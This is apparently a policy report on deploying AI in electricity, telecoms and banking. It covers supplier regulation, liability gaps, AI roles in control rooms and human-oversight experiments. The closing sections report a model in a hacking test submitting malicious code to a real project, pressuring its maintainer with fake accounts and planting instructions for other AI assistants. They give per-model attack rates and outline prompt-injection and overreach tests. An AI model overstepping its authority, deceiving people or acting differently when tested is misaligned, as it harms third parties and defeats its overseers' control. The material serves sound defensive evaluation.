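Under the Commission's draft, a system that its maker presents as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, counts as high-risk from the start. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales material promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper reads this as effectively a presumption against broadly marketed systems, which could make things harder for general-purpose AI companies. A company that advertises its AI assistant to control rooms could therefore remain the provider even if its terms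 prohibit that use. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these responsibilities, so an operator planning such a project should get the intended use confirmed in writing.

Further training is less likely to shift duties for the model itself. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A utility that adapts a large model to its outage records will use far less than that.

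### Direct supervision of critical suppliers

Finance is the only one of the three main sectors in this report with working regimes for supervising technology suppliers directly. In November 2025, EU regulators designated 19 companies as critical under DORA, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the regulators started from the registers in which financial firms list their IT contracts. They then considered how much damage a supplier's failure could do, how important its customers are, how heavily those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard the supplier would be to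 replace.

Designated suppliers face annual risk analyses, reporting duties and on-site inspections. Regulators can impose daily fines on a supplier that won't provide information or allow an inspection. They can also recommend ways to reduce risk, but a supplier can decline to follow a recommendation and explain why. As a last resort, national authorities can tell banks to stop using the supplier's service.

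The UK Treasury designated its first four critical third parties in July 2026: Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The rules had existed since January 2025 but applied to nobody until then (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, 2026). In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). The regulators can demand information from the suppliers, assess how well they would cope with disruption, and make rules for them. The suppliers must also report serious incidents to the firms affected, whereas a utility would have to negotiate for that kind of information.

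Neither list includes a company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM also develop models, but regulators designated them mainly as suppliers of cloud and other IT services. British oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole financial system, and it isn't clear whether those would include a Gemini model that a bank rents through Google Cloud.

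Dependence on outside AI is already common. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that figure from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The survey figure doesn't show how many of those systems rely on the same model, which regulators would most need to know. Parliament's Treasury Committee has urged the government to designate major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties. More designations are likely, since Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) describes a rolling programme.

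The EU's replacement test may make AI developers look less critical than they are. A bank can switch from one language model to another by changing a few lines of code, but it also has to repeat its tests, rewrite instructions that suited the old model and get the change approved. That might take weeks, during which the bank needs another way to do the work.

Regulators also may not know about an AI developer that is two steps up the supply chain. Six utilities could buy from six different integrators and believe they have spread their risk, even though all six products use the same model. In finance, DORA's registers partly reveal these shared dependencies, because firms must record important subcontractors as well as direct suppliers. NIS2 has no equivalent register for electricity companies.

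### What the providers' own terms offer

Providers' standard terms settle much of what the law leaves open. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in critical infrastructure without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 prohibits attacks on critical infrastructure, but its extra requirements for human review apply to fields such as law, healthcare and finance. Google Cloud's standard terms exclude "high risk activities", where a failure could reasonably be expected to cause death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. The examples include nuclear facilities and air traffic control. The exclusion seems to cover AI used in a grid control room too, but probably not a tool that sorts repair requests.

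A utility should therefore ask the provider for written permission for its specific use. Google has partnerships with a power company and a large phone network, so it is evidently willing to supply these sectors. Big customers usually negotiate their own contracts, most of which are confidential, but a small electricity cooperative that signs up online gets the standard terms.

Providers often guarantee a level of service to paying business customers, but if they miss it, they usually credit the customer's next bill. A guarantee of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If a model is down for 50 minutes, the customer might get a credit of 10% of that month's fee, or $3,000 on a $30,000 bill.

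These guarantees also measure only whether the service responds, not whether the response is right. In the hypothetical outage discussed earlier, an agent's bad switching plan cut off 180,000 customers, but the utility would receive no credit because the model was online throughout.

The utility could sue instead, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms generally cap liability at about what the customer paid over the previous year. In this example the cap would be $360,000, compared with an illustrative $2.7 million in costs to the utility's customers. The terms also typically exclude indirect losses, which could rule out most of the claim before the cap applied. The AI company has a fair reason for these limits, because it charges a few cents for an answer and can't see whether the answer will end up in an email or in a plan to switch off a power line.

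A utility can avoid these terms by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. But it may then have no contract with the developer and nobody to call if the model behaves strangely.

### Who has to do what

The table shows where binding EU duties exist if a contract adds none. "Twice" means two parties have overlapping duties, and "nobody" means no rule clearly assigns the task.

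| Task | High-risk AI at a designated utility | Other AI at a utility | AI for a critical function at a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce test evidence for the specific job | Covered: integrator | Nobody | Covered: bank |
| Keep logs of what the system did | Twice: integrator and utility each keep the logs they control | Nobody | Covered: bank |
| Give advance notice of a model change | Nobody, unless the required written agreement includes it | Nobody | Covered: direct supplier, if the change could materially affect the service |
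| Report an outage | Twice, if the disruption is serious and irreversible; otherwise covered by the utility | Covered: utility | Covered: bank |
| Provide emergency support | Nobody | Nobody | Covered: direct supplier |
| Compensate the operator for its losses | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The last row leaves out injuries and other harm that people may be able to claim for under product liability or national law. An American grid company would be closest to the middle column, with some extra protection from NERC's rules on logging and security.

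The bank is in the best position because DORA specifies what its contracts must include. But these duties mainly bind its direct supplier. If that supplier is an integrator that rents its model on standard terms, it may promise the bank emergency support that it cannot get from the model provider.

### A gap: nobody announces the new model

The integrator built the utility's agent for drafting switching plans and rents the model through a cloud company. Assuming the agent is not high-risk, a change can pass through this whole supply chain without anyone breaking a rule.

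The model provider decides to retire the old version. It updates its documentation and tells the cloud company, which posts a retirement date online and emails its customers, including the integrator. The integrator moves the agent to the new model, runs its usual tests and sees slightly better scores. Its contract with the utility promises a working product but doesn't specify the model, so it doesn't notify the utility.

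The new model interprets one of the utility's local abbreviations differently and treats a line marked as out for repair as available. The integrator's tests don't include that abbreviation because only this utility uses it. The dispatchers would have known to check it, but nobody told them to look.

NIS2 still makes the utility responsible for managing its supplier risk. But the utility had no information to act on, and the companies with that information had no duty to share it. A contract clause could fix this by requiring the integrator to give, for example, 30 days' notice of any model change. The integrator can only do that if the cloud company gives it at least as much notice and keeps the old version running in the meantime. Each contract in the chain therefore needs a matching clause.

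CISA and its partner agencies recommend several helpful terms, but their guidance does not oblige vendors to agree to them. Vendors should explain how AI is built into their products and where the models are hosted. They should also disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, which goes beyond the usual duty to report security vulnerabilities. The agencies also want operators to be able to switch AI features off themselves.

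### An overlap: two companies report one fire

Too many duties can also cause trouble. Suppose a designated utility uses a high-risk system to disconnect overheating transformers. The system fails to act, and a large transformer burns and will take three years to replace.

The utility must send its first notice under the infrastructure rules within 24 hours. As the user of a high-risk system, it must also immediately inform the integrator and the authority that oversees AI. The integrator then has two days to report under the AI Act, unless the Commission's broad reading of the exemption for sectors with existing reporting duties prevails.

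If the utility has kept its designation secret, the integrator doesn't know whether it has to report. But if the utility says it is reporting a serious incident under the AI Act, it more or less reveals the designation.

Each company also has only part of the evidence. The utility logs the temperatures and what the breakers did, while the integrator may log what the model received and how it responded. Neither has to combine its logs with the other's. The utility might blame the AI in its first report while the integrator blames a faulty sensor, and two authorities could then start investigating different causes.

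Two reports of a failure are better than none and may reveal more than one would. The companies can avoid most of the confusion by agreeing beforehand who will lead the investigation, how to match the times in their logs and how long to keep those logs. They should include the model provider if they can, since it may be the only one that can find out whether other customers have had the same failure.

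### The American framework of 2024

The US Department of Homeland Security tried to divide these duties in its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, published in November 2024. It wrote the framework with an advisory board that included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent company.

The framework set out recommendations for five groups: cloud and computing companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector. It asked developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessment of models that posed higher risks to infrastructure. It asked operators to be open about how they used AI and share information about its performance with developers. This sharing supports the developers' work, because they can't learn about failures in control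 rooms unless operators report them. The framework had no separate category for integrators, although they often work between developers and operators.

The voluntary framework lost its political support within about two months. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had led to the board's creation, and the department ended the memberships of its advisory committees. CISA's 2025 guidance keeps part of the idea by telling operators to agree on roles with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any integrator. The main difference is that this guidance is addressed to operators, who must persuade the other companies to take part.

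### Three possible remedies

Stronger contracts are the quickest option. An operator can ask for notice of model changes, emergency support and access to logs in its next purchase without waiting for a new law. It can also match the terms to how the system is used, since a planning tool doesn't need round-the-clock support. The main weakness is bargaining power. A national grid company may get these terms, but a town's water utility probably won't. Utilities could bargain together, or governments could set minimum terms by law, as DORA does for finance. Even a good contract mostly provides money after a failure, which does little for people who have lost power.

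A regulator that oversaw model providers directly could see how many operators depend on one model and demand information that no single customer could get. The case for watching suppliers is strong in finance, where outside companies caused a third of the IT failures covered by DORA's first annual report, according to Walker (2026) in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. That figure covers all kinds of IT suppliers, so it doesn't show that AI developers are especially unreliable.

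It would also be expensive and hard to do well. EU regulators planned to start with about 30 supervisors for the 19 companies they had designated, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. Few of those supervisors are likely to specialise in language models. British regulators are still consulting on who should pay, and will take responses until 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries. An AI developer with its staff and computers in California would raise the same difficulty.

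Customers might also become less careful if they think a regulator has approved their supplier. British ministers have tried to prevent this. In a letter published in Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026), the minister Rachel Blake wrote that designation implies no judgement on a service's quality or security and doesn't reduce regulated firms' duties.

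The third option is to leave all the liability with the operator. The public and the regulator then know who must answer for an outage, and the operator can't excuse itself by blaming its suppliers. The operator also makes the final decision on whether to use the AI. Australia's regulator followed this approach when it took Optus to court over the 2025 outage, although a contractor had done the work that triggered it. That seems fair, since Optus had supplied the wrong instructions.

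The argument is weaker for an AI model because the operator often can't find the flaw. Leaving everything to the operator may also make the provider less careful. An article in Fast Company Middle East compares this to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient and places no duties on large suppliers. The suppliers might relax their own checks because they know the restaurants will look again. A utility is less able to check than a restaurant is, because it can't examine a hosted model's training data. AI developers have other reasons to be careful, such as their reputation and the duties in the AI Act, so the effect may be smaller than the comparison suggests.

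The software industry group BSA argues in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that each company's responsibilities should fit its role. The principle is sound, although it also suits BSA's members to avoid responsibility for what their customers do. A model provider shouldn't have to guarantee a switching plan that it never sees. But only the provider can say what changed between two versions of its model, so it should have a duty to tell the businesses that depend on it about those changes.

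The operator should therefore stay answerable to the public for the service, and the law should require suppliers to give it what it needs to fulfil that duty. Extending DORA's minimum contract terms to electricity and telecoms would be a sensible start, as long as integrators had to obtain matching terms from their own suppliers. Direct supervision makes sense only for the few providers whose failure would affect many operators at once. Outside finance, nobody can yet reliably identify those providers. Requiring energy and telecoms companies to record which models their important systems use would be fairly cheap, and regulators need that information before they can decide which providers to designate for direct supervision.

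## Deciding what the AI may do

Better contracts would help an operator learn about a model's flaws, but some will still go undetected. The harm they do depends largely on the role the operator gives the model. A language model's mistake in summarising last year's outage reports would be embarrassing, but the same model could black out a town if it were allowed to open circuit breakers.

### Five possible roles

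The AI's possible roles can be ranked by how much influence they give it over the service. Roles with more influence usually leave people less time to correct it.

| Role | Example | What a wrong output can cause | Time people have to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse past data | Ranking transformers for replacement | Money spent on the wrong equipment while a weak transformer stays in service | Weeks to years |
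| Advise | Offering several ways to relieve an overloaded line | A person picks a poor option or never considers a good one | Minutes to a day |
| Propose an action for approval | Drafting a switching plan that a dispatcher accepts or rejects | An overload, or a live line where a crew is working | From seconds to a day before approval, then perhaps minutes |
| Act within fixed limits | Adjusting a battery's output within a set range | Many small errors, or a large one if the limits are wrong | None before the action, then seconds to hours |
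| Perform a safety function | Disconnecting an overheating transformer | Fire or injury if it fails to act, and a needless outage if it acts wrongly | Usually none |

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes an example of the advisory role, GridOptions, which is one of the first AI decision-support tools in a grid control room. It looks up to 24 hours ahead and offers operators several plans for preventing overloaded lines. The operators keep full control, and they may have hours to notice a bad plan for later that day.

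Advice and proposals can look alike on a screen, but an operator who gets advice in the form of several plans has to compare them, while one who gets a single finished proposal can approve it without forming an independent view.

Some events happen too fast for people to handle. NERC has seen very large electricity users cut their demand, or make it swing, within seconds. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) reports that this leaves system operators little or no time to respond. Only automation can deal with such an event in time, although it doesn't have to be AI.

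A system can also move up the ladder without anybody deciding that it should. If dispatchers approve every plan within five seconds, the agent is in effect acting alone, whatever the written procedure requires. Stewart and colleagues recommend moving up in deliberate stages. The utility first runs the AI alongside its staff without using the results, then lets it make recommendations that people approve, and automates specific functions only after the AI meets clear criteria, such as 99% of its recommendations proving correct. The order is sensible, but the percentage doesn't show whether the other 1% would have been harmless or fatal, so the operator has to work that out separately.

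### A hazard analysis of one switching recommendation

One way to do so is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT. Many older methods start with a part that breaks. This one starts with the harm and works back to the commands that could cause it, so it can also find accidents in which every part worked as designed. A simplified version has five steps:

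1. Name the losses to prevent.
2. Identify the dangerous states that could lead to those losses.
3. List the commands that could create or prolong those states.
4. Ask how the AI could issue a harmful command, omit a necessary one, or give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order.
5. Work out why each error might happen, and set rules to prevent it or catch it.

Suppose three identical power lines, A, B and C, supply a town that needs 260 megawatts. Each can safely carry 200. Line C is out for repair, so A and B carry 130 megawatts each. A crew now needs to work on line A, and an AI agent recommends disconnecting it.

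If the dispatcher follows the recommendation, line B has to carry all 260 megawatts, which is 30% above its limit. If line C had been back in service, B and C would have carried 130 megawatts each and the same recommendation would have been fine. Whether the agent is right therefore depends on whether line C is in service, and its recommendation may not mention line C.

The losses here are injury to a worker, an outage in the town and damaged equipment. The dangerous states include an overloaded line and a live line that somebody is touching. The relevant commands are to disconnect line A, to earth it (connect it to the ground, which protects the crew if someone energises it by mistake) and to reconnect it. The agent could go wrong in at least four ways:

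| The agent's error | Dangerous state | What could still prevent the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends disconnecting line A while C is out | Line B carries 260 megawatts | A power-flow calculation beforehand, or reconnecting A before the crew starts work |
| Omits the step that earths line A | The crew has no protection if the line becomes live | The crew's own voltage test and earthing |
| Recommends reconnecting line A before the crew has finished | Workers touch a live line | The crew's locks on the switches |
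| Refuses to answer, or takes ten minutes, when the dispatcher asks how to relieve line B | The overload continues until automatic protection disconnects the line | An emergency procedure that doesn't use the agent |

The next step is to look for causes. The agent might be using yesterday's outage list or might misread an abbreviation. The analysis should also include the dispatcher, because the bad command needs their approval. The dispatcher might approve it because the screen shows switch numbers but not the load line B would have to carry.

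The screen should show the expected load on every remaining line, and the agent shouldn't be able to propose reconnecting a line until the crew leader has released it. One agent may need several roles. It can reasonably propose a disconnection the day before, when an engineer has time to run the power-flow calculation. In an emergency, when the dispatcher has two minutes, it should at most advise. Only people should decide whether a line is safe to reconnect, because a mistake could kill someone at once.

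Omissions are easy to overlook. CISA and its partner agencies present a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. It leaves out the risk that the system could miss a failure, an omission step four would have caught.

### A held payment and a network change

Deciding what an AI may do with a payment is hard because no option is always safe. Suppose a bank customer sends €300,000 to buy a house, and a fraud model can hold the payment or release it. The sale may fall through if the model holds a legitimate payment, but the money may be gone within minutes if it releases a fraudulent one. Releasing a legitimate payment after the day's cut-off can do as much damage as wrongly holding it.

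The bank could let the model hold large payments by itself, as long as a person reviews each one well before the cut-off. It could also forbid the model to reject a payment permanently or close an account. Holding payments for review wouldn't work for card purchases, where a delay of even a minute is effectively a refusal. For card purchases, the bank has to limit in advance how many payments the model can decline before staff step in.

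In telecoms, the order of the commands can matter most. Suppose an agent plans an upgrade that requires staff to take a network gateway out of service. The main loss to prevent is a failed emergency call, so the plan should divert calls before locking the gateway, then unlock it later. If the agent omits the diversion or puts it after the lock, it repeats the mistake that began the 2025 Optus outage. The person approving the plan could miss this because each remaining command may be valid. The carrier has to catch the mistake before the work starts, because reversing the change later won't help someone whose call has already failed.

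### The official advice

CISA and its partners write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. They also advise operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices.

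This guidance is voluntary. It clearly advises against letting a language model decide when to shut down a boiler, but it is less clear about whether a model makes a safety decision when it drafts a switching plan that a dispatcher then approves. The dispatcher formally makes that decision, but if the dispatcher can't realistically check the plan, an operator would be wise to treat the model as having made it.

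The agencies also tell operators to consider whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI. This rules out many proposals for the top of the ladder. A conventional temperature relay can already disconnect an overheating transformer, and engineers know how to test one. If an operator uses AI, the agencies want it to fail without disrupting critical operations. Emergency plans should cover the new ways the AI can fail and explain how staff can bypass or replace it.

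NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations is also advice, not a binding standard. It treats AI as support for system operators, who remain responsible for the grid. Stewart and colleagues cite a warning from NERC that people often assume an AI reasons as they do. For example, a dispatcher who has watched an agent solve ten complicated switching problems may assume that it would never reconnect a line while a crew is working on it. That assumption would be safe for a human colleague with the same skill but may be wrong for a model.

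Stewart and colleagues, at Idaho National Laboratory, rank uses of AI by how bad the consequences could be. They separately rate the cost of not using AI:

| Use | Consequence if the AI goes wrong | Consequence of not using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | Lowest | Low |
| Finding faults | Moderate to high | High |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |

The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement and warn that the same use could rank higher or lower at another utility. The middle column mostly covers tampering, such as an attacker feeding false sensor readings to the AI, so it isn't a ranking of ordinary mistakes. Still, by these ratings, a utility has more to lose than to gain from autonomous control, while for finding faults the balance is close and may favour using AI. Stewart and colleagues therefore suggest that AI can send customers outage messages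 by itself, but that people should supervise any AI that controls a transmission breaker.

### How well people catch bad recommendations

Much of this advice relies on a person noticing the AI's mistakes. In the experiments so far, people often haven't.

The largest of these tests involved 1,053 paid software testers working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the company running the study replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that an automatic check had missed, so the testers added very little to that check.

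Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with its automatic check, so it had an interest in this result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, whereas dispatchers have far more training and know that a bad switching plan could kill a colleague. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

People did better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants who reviewed every action stopped about 60% of those seven. One likely reason they did better is that bad actions were common in Yan's experiment, while Anthropic's testers saw only one in a whole session.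 Control rooms are probably closer to Anthropic's test in this respect, because a utility wouldn't keep an agent that overstepped in more than a third of its actions.

Fewer approval requests don't necessarily help. Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules in advance, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11. That group let through about 60% of the excessive actions, mostly by approving them when asked.

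Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Real products should be wrong less often, but a lower error rate could also make doctors less suspicious.

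Explanations may not solve the problem either, although Stewart and colleagues and the cybersecurity agencies recommend them. *Transparent systems, opaque results* tested an automated aid that told people which way to manoeuvre. Participants followed its advice 75% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, so they noticed some of the errors. Those who saw more of how the aid worked followed wrong advice slightly more often than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. With fewer than 60 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

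Outside the laboratory, carelessness is harder to tell from justified trust. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who reviewed code from AI agents approved more of it over time while writing 28% fewer comments. Some may have learned that the agents were reliable. But the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which suggests they were checking less.

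Time pressure makes this worse. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had done it. They could keep writing prompts and approving actions without thinking much about the content. An operator therefore can't treat the number of clicks or approvals as evidence of careful review.

Staffing decisions can create the same pressure. Suppose a utility's analysts spend a combined 40 hours a day reviewing 700 outage requests, or about three and a half minutes on each. The utility buys an AI agent that reads the requests first, and managers cut the total review time to ten hours. The reviewers now have about 51 seconds per request to understand both the request and the agent's reasoning. The procedure still includes human approval, but that approval offers much less protection.

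Better design can make human approval more effective. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of trouble with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the approval screen was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect. A dispatcher faces the same problem if the screen shows "open breaker 4127" without the 260 megawatts on line B.

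Having people review whole plans may also help. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may have rejected many plans as a matter of taste, so the higher rate doesn't show that they caught more dangers, but they were at least reading the plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review among several alternatives to approving every action, along with having agents flag irreversible steps and state their uncertainty.

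It also matters when a reviewer sees the AI's assessment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* had 150 people judge the guilt of defendants with help from an AI that was wrong. Its errors did more damage when participants saw its assessment before making their own. Before opening the agent's plan for a scheduled outage, a dispatcher could note which lines must stay in service. This step takes time, so a utility might reserve it for plans that could injure someone or cut off many customers.

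None of these experiments tested dispatchers with real switching plans, but they make it hard to justify approval as the only protection against a serious error. Approval may even encourage people to rely on AI more. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants were more willing to use an algorithm and more confident in the result when they could adjust its answer, but the answers became less accurate.

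### The safety cost of keeping AI out

Keeping AI out of the control room also has risks, because the people there make mistakes, especially when they are overloaded. A working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, studied AI in grid operations between 2022 and 2024. It covered data overload and the growing mental load on operators as problems that AI could ease. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, argues that machine learning can help staff make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments. Stewart and colleagues add that without AI to find faults, outages may grow and last longer, and crews may learn too late about a fallen line.

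These are mostly expert opinions, but some experimental evidence supports them. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) put 47 people in charge of a simulated chemical plant. Some had an AI system that suggested the cause of a problem and the right control setting, while the others had only on-screen procedures. One scenario flooded participants with alarms. The paper reported that the AI reduced perceived workload and improved awareness of the situation. Participants who strayed further from its suggestions also tended to have worse outcomes.

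The researchers had designed the experiment so that the AI's suggestions were essentially optimal, so it measures the benefit of good advice. The mammogram experiment shows the harm from bad advice. An operator has to weigh one against the other, and a simplified calculation shows how. Suppose dispatchers handle 80% of faults correctly by themselves, 90% with correct advice and 45% with wrong advice. If p is the share of advice that is wrong, their success rate with the AI is:

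90% × (1 − p) + 45% × p

This is above 80% as long as less than about 22% of the advice is wrong. Now suppose a storm overloads the dispatchers, so that without help they would handle only 60% of faults correctly. If the other figures stay the same, the AI helps on average as long as less than 67% of its advice is wrong. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why even mediocre advice could be valuable to overwhelmed people.

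The other figures probably wouldn't stay the same, because a storm also produces conditions that are rare in the model's training data and leaves people less time to check its advice. The calculation also counts every fault equally, although restoring ten streets sooner doesn't make up for energising a line while someone is working on it.

The case for using AI is therefore strongest on the lower rungs of the ladder. An overloaded dispatcher mainly needs help finding the fault, grouping related alarms and locating the right procedure. A model can do all of this without permission to operate a switch, and the dispatcher can still check the original alarms if something seems wrong. An operator that wants to give AI more authority should have to show that the extra speed would prevent harm and that conventional automation couldn't provide that speed.

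## Alignment properties to verify before deployment

Even a model that only gives advice can cause harm that no permission setting prevents. It can claim to have run a check it skipped, or invent a line's capacity when the right document is missing. Going by the experiments so far, human reviewers will miss many of these mistakes. The operator therefore needs evidence of how the model behaves before anyone relies on it.

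Evidence of alignment is harder to get than evidence of skill. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government research body, explains that a test of skill shows what a model can do, while an alignment test has to establish whether the model will misbehave when it gets the chance. The institute says alignment tests are still at an early stage.

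Seven properties cover most of what an infrastructure operator needs to know:

| Property | What the model has to do | A failure this would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within its authority | Use only the powers the operator has granted, even if others are within reach | An agent that may only draft switching plans sends one for execution |
| Obeying the operator over hidden instructions | Treat text in its data as information and not as orders | A sentence in an outage request makes the agent skip its conflict check |
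| Reporting its actions truthfully | Describe what it did, including what it left out or got wrong | A dispatcher approves a plan because the agent falsely claims to have simulated it |
| Saying when it does not know | Decline to guess when it lacks the facts | The agent makes up the safe load for a power line |
| Stopping and handing back safely | Stop on command and leave the work in a known, safe state | Staff halt a batch of payments and then send some of them twice |
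| Behaving in service as it did under test | Take the same care whether or not it detects a test | The agent checks every plan during trials and skips checks afterwards |
| Helping with legitimate emergency work | Carry out authorised requests that would look dangerous elsewhere | The model refuses to help choose which districts to disconnect |

No regulator has set pass marks for these properties, so each operator has to choose its own. A single failure should be enough to halt the deployment for some properties, while the operator can accept a low error rate for others. Twenty runs without a failure are weak evidence in either case, because a rare fault may not have occurred in them.

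### Staying within its authority

The easiest test, asking the model what it may and may not do, provides little evidence of how it will act, as an incident in July 2026 showed. UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access on and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 test runs.

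Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They returned the model to the moment before it submitted the code and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of these, the model usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that going ahead was out of scope and would harm someone. When the researchers let it resume its task instead, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack cut this to 3 runs in 25, which is still too high a failure rate for any control room to accept.

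Six of the seven models in this comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they acknowledged, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises, to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise:

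| Model | Runs in which it tried | Main reason it gave for holding back in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
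| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 seems to have held back mostly because the attack looked too difficult. It might behave differently if an operator gave it an easier route.

A good test of whether an agent stays within its authority should therefore make the forbidden action easy and useful. A utility could build a simulated control room in which the agent is authorised only to draft plans, but its account can also send them for execution. The testers then give the agent an urgent job, and the dispatcher who must approve the plan does not reply. The agent should report that it is waiting for approval. A sensible pass mark is no unauthorised actions in any run, with failed attempts counted as actions.

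The testers should also vary how clearly they state the limit, because models differ in what they respond to. Anthropic examined other incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with an attack much less often when there were clues that it was unauthorised, while Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

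All these results come from exercises in which someone had told the model to hack something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and a utility's agent would normally have its safeguards on. But the persistence could carry over to a control room. A model that keeps looking for a way to finish a blocked task may do the same when the task is a switching plan.

### Obeying the operator over hidden instructions

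An agent reads a lot of text that its operator didn't write, and someone can plant commands in that text. Security researchers call this "prompt injection", and CISA and its partner agencies list it among the risks specific to AI in operational technology. Researchers have already manipulated experimental grid assistants this way. An AI can also plant the commands. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Mythos 5 tried to plant instructions for other AI coding assistants during the July incident.

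To test for this, an operator can take a few hundred real requests and make two copies of each, planting a harmless command in one. The command might tell the agent to skip the conflict check or mark the request as urgent. The operator should plant these commands everywhere the agent reads, including equipment names, email attachments and weather pages, and then compare the agent's outputs for the two copies. The agent passes if no planted command changes anything that could affect the service. Ideally, it also alerts staff to the command.

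Legitimate notes also contain many instructions. A generator's owner may write "do not approve unless line B stays in service", which the agent must take into account. An agent that has learned to ignore every imperative in its data would pass the first test but miss the most important sentence in the request. The test set therefore needs both genuine conditions and planted commands, and the agent has to handle both correctly.

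Passing shows only that the agent resists the commands the testers thought of. An attacker will try others, which is a reason to limit what the agent can do even if it scores perfectly.

### Reporting its own actions truthfully

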